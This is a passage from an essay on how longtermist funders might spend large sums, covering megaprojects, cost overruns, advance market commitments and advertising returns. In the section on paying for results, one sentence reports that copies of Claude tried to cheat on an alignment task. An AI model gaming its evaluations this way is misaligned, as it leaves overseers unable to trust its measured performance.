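Suppose the next dollar spent on these risks does ten times as much good as a dollar given to someone living on $500 a year. Spending could then grow tenfold, to $10 billion a year, before the cash gift became the better choice. If the next dollar does 10,000 times as much good, spending could grow to $10 trillion a year, a tenth of the world's income.

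Greaves and Tarsney also ask how the world should divide its whole income between existential risks and ordinary consumption if everyone consumed the same amount. They conclude that existential risks should get less than 1 per cent if the ratio is ten, and about 71 per cent if it is 10,000. These percentages are higher than in the cash comparison because nobody would be living on $500 a year, so an extra dollar of consumption would do less good.

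Greaves and Tarsney have the impression that some longtermists believe the ratio is ten or less and others believe it is 10,000 or more. At a ratio of ten, the $6.84 billion a year in PierreChuzeville's scenario would use up most of the good opportunities. At 10,000, it would hardly reduce them. Both results depend on logarithmic returns, which Greaves and Tarsney adopt for lack of a better-defended model. The calculation also leaves out the time needed to train people, so after a sudden surge in funding, mentors and managers could run short long before good opportunities did.

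If narrowly targeted work does run out, Greaves and Tarsney suggest that the best remaining ways to reduce existential risk, such as improving government and education, might also help people alive today. Donors could also practice patient philanthropy, investing the money now and spending it later, which requires few staff in the meantime. The $20 billion that accumulates in PierreChuzeville's scenario could be invested this way, but waiting would be of little use to a donor who expects the main danger from AI to arrive before 2033.

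## Finding projects that large organisations can carry out

A funder with more money than good proposals can wait for better ones or look for projects that can use far larger sums. The good a project does is its average return multiplied by the amount it can spend, so a project with a lower return may still do more good in total. *In current EA, scalability matters* (Wildeford, 2022) illustrates this with four invented projects.

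| Project | Cost | Units of good | Cost per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha | $100,000 | 1,000 | $100 |
| Beta | $100 million | 200,000 | $500 |
| Gamma | $1 billion | 300,000 | $3,333 |
| Cash transfers | any amount | depends on the amount | $2,000 |

A funder can pay for Alpha, Beta and Gamma only once each, but it can spend any amount on cash transfers. It can also spend $200,000 on research that finds one more project on the same terms as any of these.

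Suppose the funder has $2 billion and starts with Alpha and Beta. If it finds and funds a second Beta and gives away the rest as cash, it gets 1,300,850 units of good. (Wildeford's post prints 1,350,350, but its own figures don't add up to that.) If it finds a second Alpha instead, it gets 1,151,800. The second Beta does more good, even though each unit costs five times as much as one from Alpha, because it uses $100 million that would otherwise go to cash transfers, which cost four times as much per unit as Beta. Gamma uses the most money and is the worst choice, since $1 billion in cash would do 200,000 more units of good.

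One commenter turned this into a formula. The value of finding a project is

(its return − the return at the funding bar) × the money it can use.

Beta produces 2,000 units per million dollars and cash produces 500, so finding a second Beta is worth 1,500 × 100, or 150,000 units. Finding a second Alpha is worth 950 units.

The same commenter objected that a funder could pay for the research more than once. Finding and funding another Alpha costs $300,000, or $300 per unit, which is still cheaper than Beta. A funder who could find 177 more Alphas would do better to fund them than to fund one more Beta. But at a month each, those 177 searches would take one person almost fifteen years. The case for scale is therefore strongest when grantmakers are scarcer than money, as they were in 2026.

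Todd's *Effective altruism needs more 'megaprojects'* (2021) had made a similar argument seven months earlier. Most projects in the movement aimed to use about $10 million a year, and he wanted some that could use $100 million. He argued that three of these would do more good than ten of the usual size, even if they were a third less cost-effective. If the ten smaller projects do 100 units of good with $100 million, the three large ones do 200 units with $300 million. The extra $200 million does only half as much good per dollar as the smaller projects, so the argument works only for a funder willing to accept that return.

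The sums have grown since. A 2026 essay on the blog FreakTakes repeats Ransohoff's calculation that $50 billion a year would fund 5,000 organisations with budgets of $10 million each, or 333 with budgets of $150 million each.

### Large results and large budgets

Aird (2022), in *Why and how to be excited about megaprojects*, pointed out that the goal is a large expected impact and that the spending is a cost. Talk of megaprojects can obscure this by making a big budget sound like an achievement. Some of his favourite examples were small, such as 80,000 Hours and Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*. He thought they might have been worth a megaproject's budget, but that it was better that they hadn't needed one.

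A commenter replied that doubling a project's budget has the same effect as doubling its efficiency, because impact is budget multiplied by efficiency. Aird answered that doubling the budget also takes twice as many people away from other work. He still wanted people to look for large projects deliberately, because few people in the movement had thought about them after years of tight budgets, and because running one would teach skills needed for the next.

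### Signs that a project can grow

*Four Ways to Scale Up* (Flyvbjerg, 2021) describes a programme that built 20,000 schools and classrooms in Nepal in the 1990s and 2000s. Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects at Oxford and helped to plan the programme, credits its success to speed and to simple designs that builders could repeat. The programme had four features that make a project easier to expand.

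1. Somebody can specify the tasks in advance. The planners drew up three basic designs, and the slope of the mountain determined which one a village used.
2. Somebody else can check the output. An inspector can compare a finished school with its plan.
3. The staff come from an existing trade or need little training. Villagers helped to build their own schools.
4. The organisation can copy a unit that works. The programme covered 19 districts in its first year and all 75 by 2004.

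A big project may have none of these features. Flyvbjerg's example is the Channel Tunnel, which has a fixed capacity but has had demand for just over half of it. The owner of a wind farm, by contrast, can add turbines one at a time as demand grows.

These features show that an organisation can produce more units, but not that the units do good. Builders can easily copy a classroom, but it is no use without a teacher. Some valuable projects also lack these features. According to FreakTakes, Warren Weaver of the Rockefeller Foundation put about 80 per cent of his division's budget into molecular biology for roughly two decades from the 1930s. There was no trade to hire from, and many of the key experiments of the first five years barely worked. Yet by 1965, people the foundation had funded had won 15 of the 18 Nobel Prizes for molecular biology. Weaver's method relied on picking outstanding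 scientists and waiting, so it doesn't answer Gooen's question about organisations that can manage without such scientists.

### Six kinds of project

The table compares some candidate projects. Three of the costs are based on assumed prices: $30 for a reusable respirator, $250,000 a year for each member of a research team (including equipment), and $100,000 a year for an assistant.

| Project | Rough cost | Scarce input | Main risk |
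|---|---|---|---|
| Data on biological risks | $10 million to $100 million a year | People who know which data would change a decision | Software that fails, or data that help an attacker |
| Respirators for 10 million workers | $300 million | Storage and delivery | Governments buy fewer of their own |
| Pathogen monitoring at all US ports of entry | $700 million, then $700 million a year | Officials ready to act on a warning | False or ignored alarms |
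| Training for AI safety researchers | About $20 million a year for MATS | Mentors | More graduates than jobs |
| A focused research organisation of 25 people for six years | $37.5 million | Founders with a well-defined goal | Nobody uses the result |
| Assistants for 100 researchers | $10 million a year | The researchers themselves | Supervision takes up the time saved |

The first row is Gooen's own suggestion. He observed in the *Long-Term Future Fund* thread that the movement tried to solve most problems with experienced researchers. He considered this a strength, but very hard to expand. He could imagine more work that relied on engineering or marketing, such as an organisation to manage information and metrics about biological risks. There are already many programmers and data engineers, and a client can check whether a database is accurate and up to date. A few experts would still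 have to choose what to measure and what to keep secret. The LTFF could not fund such an organisation at the time because, Habryka said, it lacked the capacity to judge one with a budget of $1 million a year well enough to keep funding it.

Protective equipment has all four features. In *EA megaprojects continued*, Grimm, Hobbhahn and colleagues note that most of it is cheap, easy to store and useful against almost any pathogen. But they rank a stockpile among their weaker ideas because countries such as the United States and Britain had already set up or expanded their own, and because upkeep takes a lot of work. They see more value in an international stockpile for people who must keep moving around during a pandemic and can't get equipment from existing ones. The return on adding to such a stockpile stays fairly steady until each of those people has a respirator, then falls almost to nothing.

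To find new pathogens early, laboratories would sequence the genetic material in sewage from cities, airports and hospitals. Grimm and colleagues take their costs from the Nucleic Acid Observatory proposal, and suggest that about $100 million might pay for a smaller version covering one to three coastal states. Running the full network would cost several times what Coefficient Giving spent on biosecurity in part of 2026. Technicians can do this work by following a written procedure, and an inspector can slip a harmless genetic sequence into a sample to check whether the laboratory finds it.

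The network is easy to expand by copying sites, but each new site adds less than the last. Suppose every site has an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting a new outbreak in its first month. The chance that at least one of *n* sites detects it is 1 − 0.9^*n*, which is 65 per cent with ten sites, 88 per cent with twenty and 98.5 per cent with forty. The second twenty sites cost as much as the first twenty but add only 11 percentage points. The network could therefore keep growing long after the return on new sites had fallen below a funder's threshold. Early detection also achieves little if health officials wait for more evidence before they act.

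Research training has fewer of these features. A programme can copy its timetable, housing and admissions process, as MATS has done, but not its mentors. It may also take years to find out whether a graduate's research is any good. Funders also need to make sure there will be jobs for the graduates, to avoid a glut like the one in American biomedicine.

A focused research organisation builds one tool or data set and then closes or hands it over. A guest on The Bioinformatics CRO Podcast said that universities struggle to get 20 or 30 academics to build one complicated system together for five to seven years, because each of them needs a thesis or papers of their own. A start-up can assemble such a team, the guest said, but by then it needs a clear path to revenue. Adam Marblestone, one of the idea's main advocates, said on the Clearer Thinking podcast that an industrial team starts with what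 it wants to build and then works out which engineers and managers to hire. He named E11 Bio, a neuroscience group, as an existing focused research organisation.

This model depends less on top researchers than a university laboratory does, because most of the team can be engineers. But each new goal needs a new founder who can define it, so a funder who wants to spend $375 million this way must find ten founders.

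Support staff help people who are already doing good work get more done. Jonas Vollmer suggested paying for research assistants and paying universities to release academics from teaching. Gleave suggested topping up low salaries. For example, if he would pay somebody $100,000 a year to do their work independently and their employer pays $60,000, he would be happy to add the other $40,000, provided they had a good plan for using it. An assistant who costs $100,000 a year and frees a fifth of a researcher's time is worth hiring if that researcher's work is worth more than $500,000 a year. AI agents now do some of an assistant's work, but the number of researchers limits how much a funder can spend on assistants or agents.

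Some well-known types of large organisation would do little to reduce the dependence on top people. Grimm and colleagues also propose a think tank on the scale of the Brookings Institution, which spends over $90 million a year, or RAND, which spends about $340 million. They warn that trusted senior people may be harder to find than the money. They suggest three to five institutes modelled on Germany's Max Planck Society, whose 86 institutes had an average budget of roughly €30 million in 2019. Together, the new institutes would cost €90 million to €150 million a year, and they would compete with other organisations for the same researchers.

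### Paying for results

All the projects above require a funder to choose who does the work. A prize or an advance purchase commitment lets the funder describe the result it wants and pay whoever achieves it. Funders call this *pull* funding, and they call ordinary grants *push* funding.

A prize suits a result that somebody needs to achieve only once. The Ansari X Prize offered $10 million to the first private team to fly a crewed craft to space twice within two weeks. By the time a team won in 2004, the 26 entrants had spent a total of more than $100 million, over ten times the prize. An average entrant spent almost $4 million for a one-in-26 chance of $10 million, worth about $385,000, so the teams must have had other reasons to compete, such as fame or the hope of selling flights. A prize for something that nobody will buy afterwards, such as a shelter against a pandemic, would probably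 attract much less outside money. It would also exclude charities that can't pay for the work until they win.

An advance market commitment creates the missing customers. Donors promise to buy a product that doesn't yet exist, or to top up the price poor countries pay for it. The best-known case is a vaccine against pneumococcus, a bacterium that was killing more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. In 2007 five countries and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion, about as much as 40,000 average LTFF grants. *Advance Market Commitments* (2020), by Kremer, Levin and Snyder, who all helped to design the scheme, describes what happened.

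Vaccines suited to poor countries were already in late trials, so the main problem was getting companies to build enough factories. Suppose a dose costs $2 to make once the factory exists. A company needs more than $2 a dose to recover the cost of the factory, but after building it, the company would rather sell at $2.10 than not sell at all. Buyers know this and can press for a low price. A company that expects this pressure will build too small a factory, or none. Economists call this a hold-up problem.

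The donors linked the money to capacity, because with a fixed subsidy on each dose, a single supplier with a small factory could still have collected the whole fund, just more slowly. They estimated the need at 200 million doses a year, and a company that promised to supply *X* million a year for ten years received *X*/200 of the fund. GSK and Pfizer each promised 30 million doses a year at first, which entitled each to 15 per cent, or $225 million. In return, they agreed to charge no more than $3.50 a dose.

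By 2016, 60 of the 73 eligible countries were using the vaccine, and annual supply exceeded 160 million doses. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified in 2019 at a reported $2 a dose. Kremer and colleagues estimate that the vaccines had saved 700,000 lives by then.

That figure measures what the vaccines achieved, but nobody knows how many of these children would have received one without the commitment. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which the same agency bought over a similar period without a commitment. Coverage in poor countries caught up with the world average almost five years faster for the pneumococcal vaccine. If its coverage had grown as slowly as that of the rotavirus vaccine, 67 million fewer infants would have received it, and over 12 million years of healthy life would have been lost. If the commitment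 caused the whole difference, donors paid at most $125 in subsidies for each of those years, not counting the other costs of buying and delivering the vaccine. A comparison with a single other vaccine can't exclude other explanations, but even a fraction of that effect would make the scheme a good use of money.

The companies probably got a generous deal, since both continued to supply the vaccine after the price fell to $2.90. Kremer and colleagues defend the higher price because so many more people would have died if the companies had refused. On their assumptions, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 even if there was only a 4 per cent risk that the companies would refuse the lower offer.

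The method works only if everyone can agree whether a supplier has delivered. A regulator can check whether a vaccine prevents disease, and a clinic can count doses. In 2022 Ransohoff helped launch Frontier, through which companies promised to buy $925 million of carbon removal by 2030. Engineers can estimate the tonnes removed. If a donor promised $1 billion for a safe AI system, there would be no accepted test for deciding who had earned it. A score would be easier to verify but could reward the wrong thing, as Anthropic found when copies of Claude tried to cheat on its alignment task.

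Even a careful specification can leave out what users need. A country is unlikely to pay for a vaccine it can't use, so Kremer and colleagues want countries to pay part of the price of products that are still far from the market. In *Designing Advance Market Commitments for New Vaccines*, Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2022) find that the best design depends heavily on how far the product has developed.

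Grimm and colleagues suggest commitments to buy antiviral drugs, cheap sequencing and better protective equipment. For example, a donor could promise to buy ten million respirators that filter a stated share of particles, cost under $30 and stay comfortable for an eight-hour shift. The donor could ask hospitals to pay a tenth of the price. Respirators are also a good choice because a failed design does little harm. This matters because, as with impact certificates, a competitor for a prize loses only its own stake even if its work causes a disaster.

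### Why very large projects go over budget

Most of the evidence on very large projects is discouraging. In *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, Flyvbjerg (2014) reports that nine out of ten projects costing $1 billion or more go over budget. On average, rail projects cost 44.7 per cent more and attract 51.4 per cent fewer passengers than planned. If benefits are proportional to passengers, a railway that promised $2 of benefit for each dollar spent would deliver about 67 cents.

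*Why are Megaprojects, Including Nuclear Power Plants, Delivered Overbudget and Late?* (2018) summarises Flyvbjerg's explanation. Contractors understate costs to win approval, and planners are too optimistic. He calls the result "survival of the unfittest", because the projects that look best on paper often have the least honest forecasts. This is the optimizer's curse, made worse by people who gain from the error. A charity hoping for a $100 million grant is also tempted to understate its costs.

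Cost overruns vary greatly between types of project. *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou, 2026) compares the final cost of 11,011 projects with the estimate at the time of the decision to build. The table shows some of the 23 types.

| Type | Projects | Average overrun | Share more than 50% over budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solar power | 41 | 1% | 2% |
| Wind power | 84 | 12% | 7% |
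| Pipelines | 437 | 14% | 10% |
| Roads | 2,086 | 15% | 10% |
| Buildings | 186 | 58% | 28% |
| Information technology | 5,360 | 73% | 18% |
| Nuclear power | 196 | 120% | 55% |
| Olympic Games | 21 | 157% | 76% |

Flyvbjerg and colleagues think the best-performing projects do well because builders assemble them from identical parts, such as solar cells or lengths of pipe. The projects they classed as modular (solar power, wind power, electricity transmission and pipelines) went over budget by 12 per cent on average, compared with 54 per cent for the others.

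The groups differ even more in their extreme overruns. The fitted curves imply that about half of the projects outside the modular group that cost at least twice their estimate would cost at least four times as much as estimated, compared with only about one in six in the modular group. The curve for projects outside the modular group includes so many extreme overruns that its average is infinite, so the 54 per cent figure depends on which of these overruns happened to be in the sample.

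The test is partly circular. There is no accepted measure of how modular a project is, so Flyvbjerg and colleagues classified the four types with the smallest overruns as modular. Any four types chosen that way would beat the rest. Pipelines count as modular with an overrun of 14 per cent, but roads, at 15 per cent, do not. Information technology also makes up half of the other group, and without it that group's average overrun would be about 33 per cent. The ranking doesn't depend on this grouping, and it still suggests that repeated, familiar construction is much safer than building something for the first time.

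### Whether programmes that start small do better

*How to Solve Big Problems* (Ansar and Flyvbjerg, 2022) compares one-off projects with what it calls platforms, which start small and grow by repeating and improving a design. Its main example is space flight. The 118 NASA missions with cost data went over budget by 90 per cent on average, and half of them by more than 46 per cent. For 16 SpaceX missions, the average overrun was 1.1 per cent.

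The two figures have different baselines. NASA's overruns are measured against its own estimate when it decided to go ahead, and SpaceX's against the price it had offered a customer. If a rocket costs more than expected under a fixed-price contract, the company bears the loss and the customer sees no overrun. Ansar and Flyvbjerg acknowledge this problem and show that SpaceX could not have survived if it had charged a tenth of its true costs, but that doesn't rule out smaller losses. Their evidence on development costs is more convincing. SpaceX spent about $390 million to develop its Falcon 9 rocket, including work on an earlier rocket, and NASA estimated that it would have spent between $1.7 billion and $4 billion to do the same job.

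Ansar and Flyvbjerg's other examples of platforms include the iPhone and container shipping. These are famous successes, and the comparison leaves out companies that started small and failed to grow. The argument for starting small still makes sense, because the owner can learn from each unit and stop before spending much. Stopping early also wastes less, since a training programme that closes after three cohorts has still trained people, while a half-built dam is useless.

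Construction overruns are also a poor guide to an organisation that spends most of its money on salaries. A charity with a $10 million grant can't spend $15 million unless somebody gives it more. If its plans were too optimistic, it will deliver less, or deliver late, though its accounts may look healthy. The closest parallel to a cost overrun is therefore a shortfall in results, like the railway's shortfall in passengers. A funder should compare the cost of each useful result with the original forecast, and treat a request for more money as a new decision.

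Data organisations deserve more caution. *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns* (2022), by Flyvbjerg and five colleagues, finds so many extreme cost overruns in information technology that no meaningful average exists. In one of the worst cases, the British government tried to build a single set of digital systems for the health service in England. According to Ansar and Flyvbjerg, the budget rose from £2.3 billion to £12.4 billion before the government decided to dismantle the programme in 2011, and even generous estimates put the benefits at a quarter of the cost.

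A monitoring network would combine both kinds of work. The sampling sites resemble wind turbines, each a copy of the last, while the software that recognises a new pathogen in their data is a one-off. The $700 million set-up would cost $784 million if it went over budget by the modular group's average, and $1.08 billion if it went over by the other group's. Every site depends on the software, so a funder should want to see it working with data from a few airports before paying to equip the rest.

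## Using advertising and mass outreach

Advertising needs no construction and very few staff, so it looks like an easy way to spend a large sum. A funder can buy space on YouTube or television without finding any experts, and can buy a hundred times as much the next month. Gooen suggested it to the Long-Term Future Fund's managers in 2020 because he thought some campaigns would stay cost-effective up to millions of dollars. Bergal agreed that the opportunity was big but wanted the marketing to be better targeted.

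80,000 Hours spent $2.65 million on marketing in 2022, up from about $120,000 the year before, and had one full-time marketer for most of the year. Its marketing spending was nearly twice what the LTFF's five managers gave away in 2020. Newsletter sign-ups rose from 30,000 to 167,000. If they would otherwise have stayed at 30,000, each extra subscriber cost about $18, including the free books that many received.

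The charity could therefore use money instead of staff, at least to collect email addresses, but money did less to increase people's interest. The time visitors spent on the charity's website rose by 38 per cent in 2022, after falling by 20 per cent in 2021, but by almost every measure the new audience seemed less inclined to follow its advice.

### From a viewer to a new worker

A funder can measure the price of a campaign in three ways.

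- The *cost per person reached* is the spending divided by the number of different people who saw the message.
- The *cost per lasting change of view* is the spending divided by the number of people who, a year later, hold a different view because of the campaign.
- The *cost per new worker* is the spending divided by the number of people who take a job in the field and would not otherwise have done so.

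*YouTube Remarketing* describes a $205 test that showed videos to people who had already visited a website. It reached an estimated 4,937 people, at about 4 cents each. Suppose a funder could spend $1 million at the same price, and the message immediately changed the views of 0.7 per cent of viewers, roughly the effect researchers have found for political advertisements. Suppose also that one in ten of those changes lasted a year, and that one in 1,000 of the people who stayed convinced went to work in the field.

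| Result | People | Cost each |
|---|---|---|
| Reached | 24 million | $0.04 |
| Changed their view at once | 168,000 | $6 |
| Still held the new view a year later | 16,800 | $60 |
| Became new workers | 17 | $60,000 |

Todd estimated in 2021 that one more person in even a supporting role was typically worth at least $400,000, so $60,000 per worker would be a bargain. But the last two shares are invented. If one in 10,000 of the people convinced became workers, each worker would cost $600,000. Only the 4-cent figure is easy to check, and it is almost no help in estimating what a worker would cost.

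Advertising a course to likely applicants takes fewer steps. In *Cost-effectiveness analysis of ~1260 USD worth of social media ads*, forum user gergo (2024) reported getting 53 to 57 extra applicants for introductory courses on effective altruism and AI safety, at $22 to $24 each. If one applicant in 50 eventually joined the field because of the course, each new worker would cost about $1,150 in advertising, plus the cost of teaching all 50. But the whole campaign cost only about $1,260, so its results can't show what another million dollars would buy.

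### Why the next advertisement does less

Advertisers run out of new people to reach. Suppose a million students would be suitable for a field, and each advertisement view costs 4 cents and goes to one of them at random. After an average of *k* views per student, the share who have seen the advertisement at least once is 1 − e^(−*k*).

| Spending | New people reached | Cost per new person |
|---|---|---|
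| First $40,000 | 632,000 | 6 cents |
| Second $40,000 | 233,000 | 17 cents |
| Third $40,000 | 86,000 | 47 cents |
| Fourth $40,000 | 31,000 | $1.27 |

Repeating an advertisement can be useful because some people need to see a message several times before they act on it, but it can also annoy people. 80,000 Hours could limit how often each platform showed someone its advertisements, but not how often that person saw them across all platforms.

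Large companies seem to advertise well past the point where more advertising pays. Shapiro, Hitsch and Tuchman (2021), in *TV Advertising Effectiveness and Profitability*, studied 288 brands of groceries and other household goods in the United States. They compared sales in the same stores in weeks with more and less advertising, adjusting for prices, seasons and national trends. This was not an experiment, but companies buy most television advertising in bulk and well in advance, so the exact week in which a city sees an advertisement is partly accidental.

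For the median brand, a 1 per cent increase in advertising raised sales by 0.014 per cent, so doubling its advertising would raise sales by about 1 per cent. More than 80 per cent of the brands lost money on an average week's advertising, given what they spent in the other weeks. Only about a third earned back the cost of their advertising as a whole. If brands make 30 cents of profit on each dollar of sales, the median brand lost 57 cents of every dollar it spent on television advertising.

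These brands were already famous, and an unfamiliar cause may gain much more from its first advertisements. But Shapiro and colleagues suggest that managers may overspend because they fear for their jobs if anyone finds out that their campaigns are unprofitable, and that some companies start with an inflated belief in advertising and never correct it. This is more worrying for funders, because a charity's marketing director has the same reasons to be optimistic.

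### Why the results are hard to measure

A company that wanted to correct its beliefs would need an enormous experiment. In *The Unfavorable Economics of Measuring the Returns to Advertising*, Lewis and Rao (2015) analysed 25 online experiments in which large American retailers and financial firms spent $2.8 million on advertising. Most of these reached millions of customers, but the median confidence interval for the return on the money was more than 100 percentage points wide. A typical experiment could not distinguish a campaign that lost half its cost from one that made a profit of nearly half its cost.

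An earlier draft, Lewis and Rao's *On the Near Impossibility of Measuring the Returns to Advertising* (2013), uses a typical campaign to show why. The campaign costs 14 cents per person, and the retailer keeps half of every sale as profit. To earn a 25 per cent return, it has to sell an extra 35 cents' worth of goods per person. But customers' spending over the two weeks averages $7 with a standard deviation of $75, because most people buy nothing and a few buy a lot. If *N* people see the advertisement and *N* do not, the expected test statistic is

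*t* = √(*N*/2) × (effect ÷ standard deviation).

The retailer would detect the effect about 95 per cent of the time with a million people in each group (*t* = 3.3), but only about 25 per cent of the time with 100,000 (*t* = 1.04).

That only tests whether the advertising had any effect. To tell a 25 per cent return from breaking even, the retailer has to detect a difference of 7 cents. This is a fifth as large as in the first test, so the experiment needs 25 times as many people, or 50 million.

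Suppose half the public already holds the view that the $1 million campaign promotes. By the same formula, a survey would need about 220,000 people to detect an immediate change of 0.7 percentage points as reliably as in the two-million-person experiment. A year later, when the change has shrunk to 0.07 points, the survey would need 22 million people, nearly as many as the campaign reached. At $1 an answer, that survey would cost $22 million, or 22 times as much as the campaign.

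Without an experiment, comparing people who saw an advertisement with people who did not can give a badly wrong estimate of its effect, because advertisers aim at likely buyers. In an example from Lewis and Rao, an advertisement costs half a cent to show and each extra customer brings in $30 of profit, so it breaks even by winning one viewer in 6,000. If the people who saw it were already 10 percentage points more likely to buy, that difference would be 600 times as large as the effect of the advertisement.

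Lewis and Rao caution that their results may not hold for small firms or new products. Few people find an obscure newsletter on their own, so 80,000 Hours could count sign-ups and drop the advertisements that brought in few. Career changes are harder to track, since people who change their plans because of the charity do so about two years, on average, after first hearing of it. Eighteen months after a small set of advertisements in 2017, 70 people who had first found the charity through them said it had changed their career plans. At least one had moved into work that the charity especially valued. Some of the 70 would presumably have found the charity anyway.

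### Advertising in elections

Evidence about persuasion is better for political campaigns, because researchers can randomly assign people to watch an advertisement and then ask how they will vote. *The small effects of political advertising are small regardless of context* (Coppock, Hill and Vavreck, 2020) reports 59 such experiments from the 2016 American presidential campaign, with 49 advertisements and 34,000 people. Some participants watched one or two campaign advertisements, and others watched one for car insurance.

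The campaign advertisements moved opinions of the candidate by an average of 0.05 points on a five-point scale. They moved voting intentions by 0.7 percentage points, which was not statistically significant. The effects were about equally small for Democrats and Republicans, for attacks and praise, and early and late in the campaign. A funder is therefore unlikely to get much more out of a campaign by finding the perfect message or audience.

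Coppock and colleagues questioned people right after they watched the advertisements, when the effect should have been near its largest. In a later field experiment, Coppock, Green and Porter (2022) bought more than 1.1 million showings of political advertisements and compared results across voting precincts. The advertisements had little effect on the Democratic vote share. The researchers add that such effects usually fade fast. But Coppock notes in *Political ads have little persuasive power* (2020) that a small effect can decide a close election, and that advertisements also make a candidate's name known.

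One of the largest attempts at this kind of advertising by people concerned with long-term risks failed badly. In 2022 Carrick Flynn, a political newcomer who wanted to prevent pandemics, ran in the Democratic primary for a new congressional seat in Oregon. A political action committee funded largely by Sam Bankman-Fried spent more than $11 million supporting him. According to Willamette Week's *A Crypto Billionaire’s Campaign Spending Achieved Little in Oregon* (2022), total spending for Flynn was $14 million, or $1,217 for each vote he won. Andrea Salinas, a state legislator, beat him at a cost of $101 a vote. Early returns on election night showed her with 41 per cent and him with 19 per cent, according to Willamette Week's *Crypto-Backed Oregon Congressional Candidate Loses to Andrea Salinas* (2022).

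Cost per vote exaggerates the failure, because an unknown candidate needs more advertising than a known one. Cost per expected seat is a better measure, since only the winner gets a seat. If the $14 million gave Flynn a 20 per cent chance of winning that he would not otherwise have had, the donors paid $70 million per expected seat. Whether that was too much depends on what one new member of Congress could do. A supporter, writing in *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, hoped that Flynn could have improved pandemic bills in committee, and thought that the lessons from the race might be worth more than it cost.

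The money may also have done harm. Willamette Week reports that some observers saw a backlash against the spending, and that Flynn never tried to meet the mayor of the district's largest city. Most voters knew him only from television. *To those who contributed to Carrick Flynn in Oregon CD 6* complains that Salinas's supporters had to give a lot of money to counter heavy advertising, some of it untrue, and that she then faced a wealthy Republican in a very tight race. If Flynn's donors preferred Salinas to the Republican, their spending had weakened the candidate they would soon want to win.

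### A campaign that may have backfired

Between 1998 and 2004 the American government spent nearly $1 billion on the National Youth Anti-Drug Media Campaign. *The Best Laid Plans* (Hornik and Jacobsohn, 2009) summarises an evaluation ordered by Congress. Interviewers visited a nationally representative sample of young people, initially 8,117, four times and asked which advertisements they remembered and what they thought about marijuana.

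Marijuana use among young people was the same in 2004 as in 2000, despite an anti-drug campaign that succeeded by the usual measure of advertising. More than 94 per cent of young people remembered seeing anti-drug messages, and the typical young person saw two or three a week. Marijuana use was no lower among those who had seen more of the advertising.

The campaign may have made some attitudes worse. Among young people who had never used marijuana, 82.3 per cent of those who saw fewer than four advertisements a month said at the next interview that they definitely intended to avoid it, compared with 78.4 per cent of those who saw twelve or more. In one comparison, young people who had seen more advertising were also slightly more likely to start using the drug. Hornik and Jacobsohn suggest that so many warnings may have made drug use seem common.

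The evidence of harm is tentative. Nobody randomly assigned the advertising, so the young people who remembered more of it may have differed in ways the researchers could not adjust for, and most analyses found no effect in either direction. The evidence is firmer that the campaign produced no visible benefit for nearly $1 billion, at least in preventing first use. The evaluation did not measure whether the campaign persuaded existing users to stop.

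Other campaigns for the same age group seem to have worked. In *Association Between The Real Cost Media Campaign and Smoking Initiation Among Youths*, researchers estimated that an anti-smoking campaign had kept 348,398 young Americans from starting to smoke between 2014 and 2016. This estimate also rests on an association rather than an experiment, but the campaign's designers had tested their messages on young people beforehand. Ohio State University's *National anti-drug campaign succeeds in lowering marijuana use, study suggests* describes a 2011 study with encouraging results for a redesigned anti-drug campaign. One of the researchers said that repeating familiar risks probably would not reach the teenagers most likely to experiment with drugs.

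A campaign about AI risk could backfire too, for example by attracting investors to AI. Testing the message on a few thousand people first would cost far less than the campaign and could reveal a large backlash, though not a small or slow one.

### Videos about AI risk

Organisations worried about AI have also made videos that people choose to watch. In *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, Abramovitch and Chen (2025) compared several channels by multiplying the minutes people watched by three scores, for the importance of the audience, how well the video conveyed its message, and their own agreement with that message. They divided these adjusted minutes by the cost, including the creators' time. Good channels produced 150 to 300 adjusted minutes per dollar, while paying YouTube to promote a video would buy about 8 unadjusted minutes for the same money.

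The comparison favours the channels because a generous score for the audience can multiply a channel's minutes several times over. The table compares unadjusted minutes, including those for two videos that 80,000 Hours released in 2025.

| Method | Minutes watched per dollar |
|---|---|
| Paid promotion on YouTube, by Abramovitch and Chen's estimate | 8 |
| A Super Bowl advertisement, not counting production | 8 |
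| The $205 test on website visitors | 65 |
| 80,000 Hours' second video | 154 |
| 80,000 Hours' first video | 545 |

The first video, about a scenario in which AI might destroy humanity, cost roughly $160,000. By the end of the year, people had watched it 8.9 million times, for a total of 1.4 million hours at 11 cents an hour. 80,000 Hours' video team had expected 15,000 to 50,000 views. With 50,000 views of the same average length, an hour would have cost about $20, far more than in the $205 test. The second video, about the misbehaviour of Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, reached 2.7 million views, so the first video's success was not entirely luck. But a funder who pays for a hundred new channels should expect many to get few viewers.

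A funder also can't get more hit videos just by paying for them. Each of the two videos took nine to eleven weeks, and the team says scriptwriting is its biggest obstacle to making more. It also credits a presenter who understands the subject deeply and an editor with a background in film. The best videos get people's attention very cheaply, but they depend on a few talented people, a dependence Gooen hoped advertising would avoid. Paid promotion is much easier to expand but costs more per minute watched.

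The video team has no good data on who watches or whether they do anything afterwards, so nobody knows what a minute of viewing is worth. The team guesses that an hour of viewing is worth between a third and a three-hundredth of an hour spent reading the charity's website. On that guess, the first video cost between 33 cents and $33 for the equivalent of each hour of reading.

The scores in the comparison are nearly as uncertain. In the comments on *How cost-effective are AI safety YouTubers?*, one creator calculated that he produced 389 adjusted minutes per dollar, not the 18 on the published list. The two sides disagreed about how many people had watched, whether unpaid weeks of work counted as a cost, and how good his videos were. Abramovitch defended his method of counting costs and invited readers to enter their own scores.

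The comparison also gives rare evidence of what it costs to recruit a new worker. When Abramovitch asked roughly 50 people which AI safety creators they watched, everyone named Robert Miles first, and three said they worked in the field because of his videos. Abramovitch estimates that Miles's channel cost about $1 million over ten years. If the videos recruited only those three, each cost about $330,000. The videos probably also recruited people he did not ask, which would lower the figure, but some of the three might have entered the field anyway, which would raise it.

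### Whom to reach

Bergal wanted targeted marketing, and Gleave's opposition to growth at the expense of quality also supports it. The arithmetic favors targeting when the aim is to find recruits. Suppose one person in 10,000 among the general public could do good work in a field, compared with one in 100 on certain degree courses. If reaching a member of the public costs 4 cents and reaching a student on those courses costs 40 cents, the cost per suitable person reached is $400 for the public and $40 for the students.

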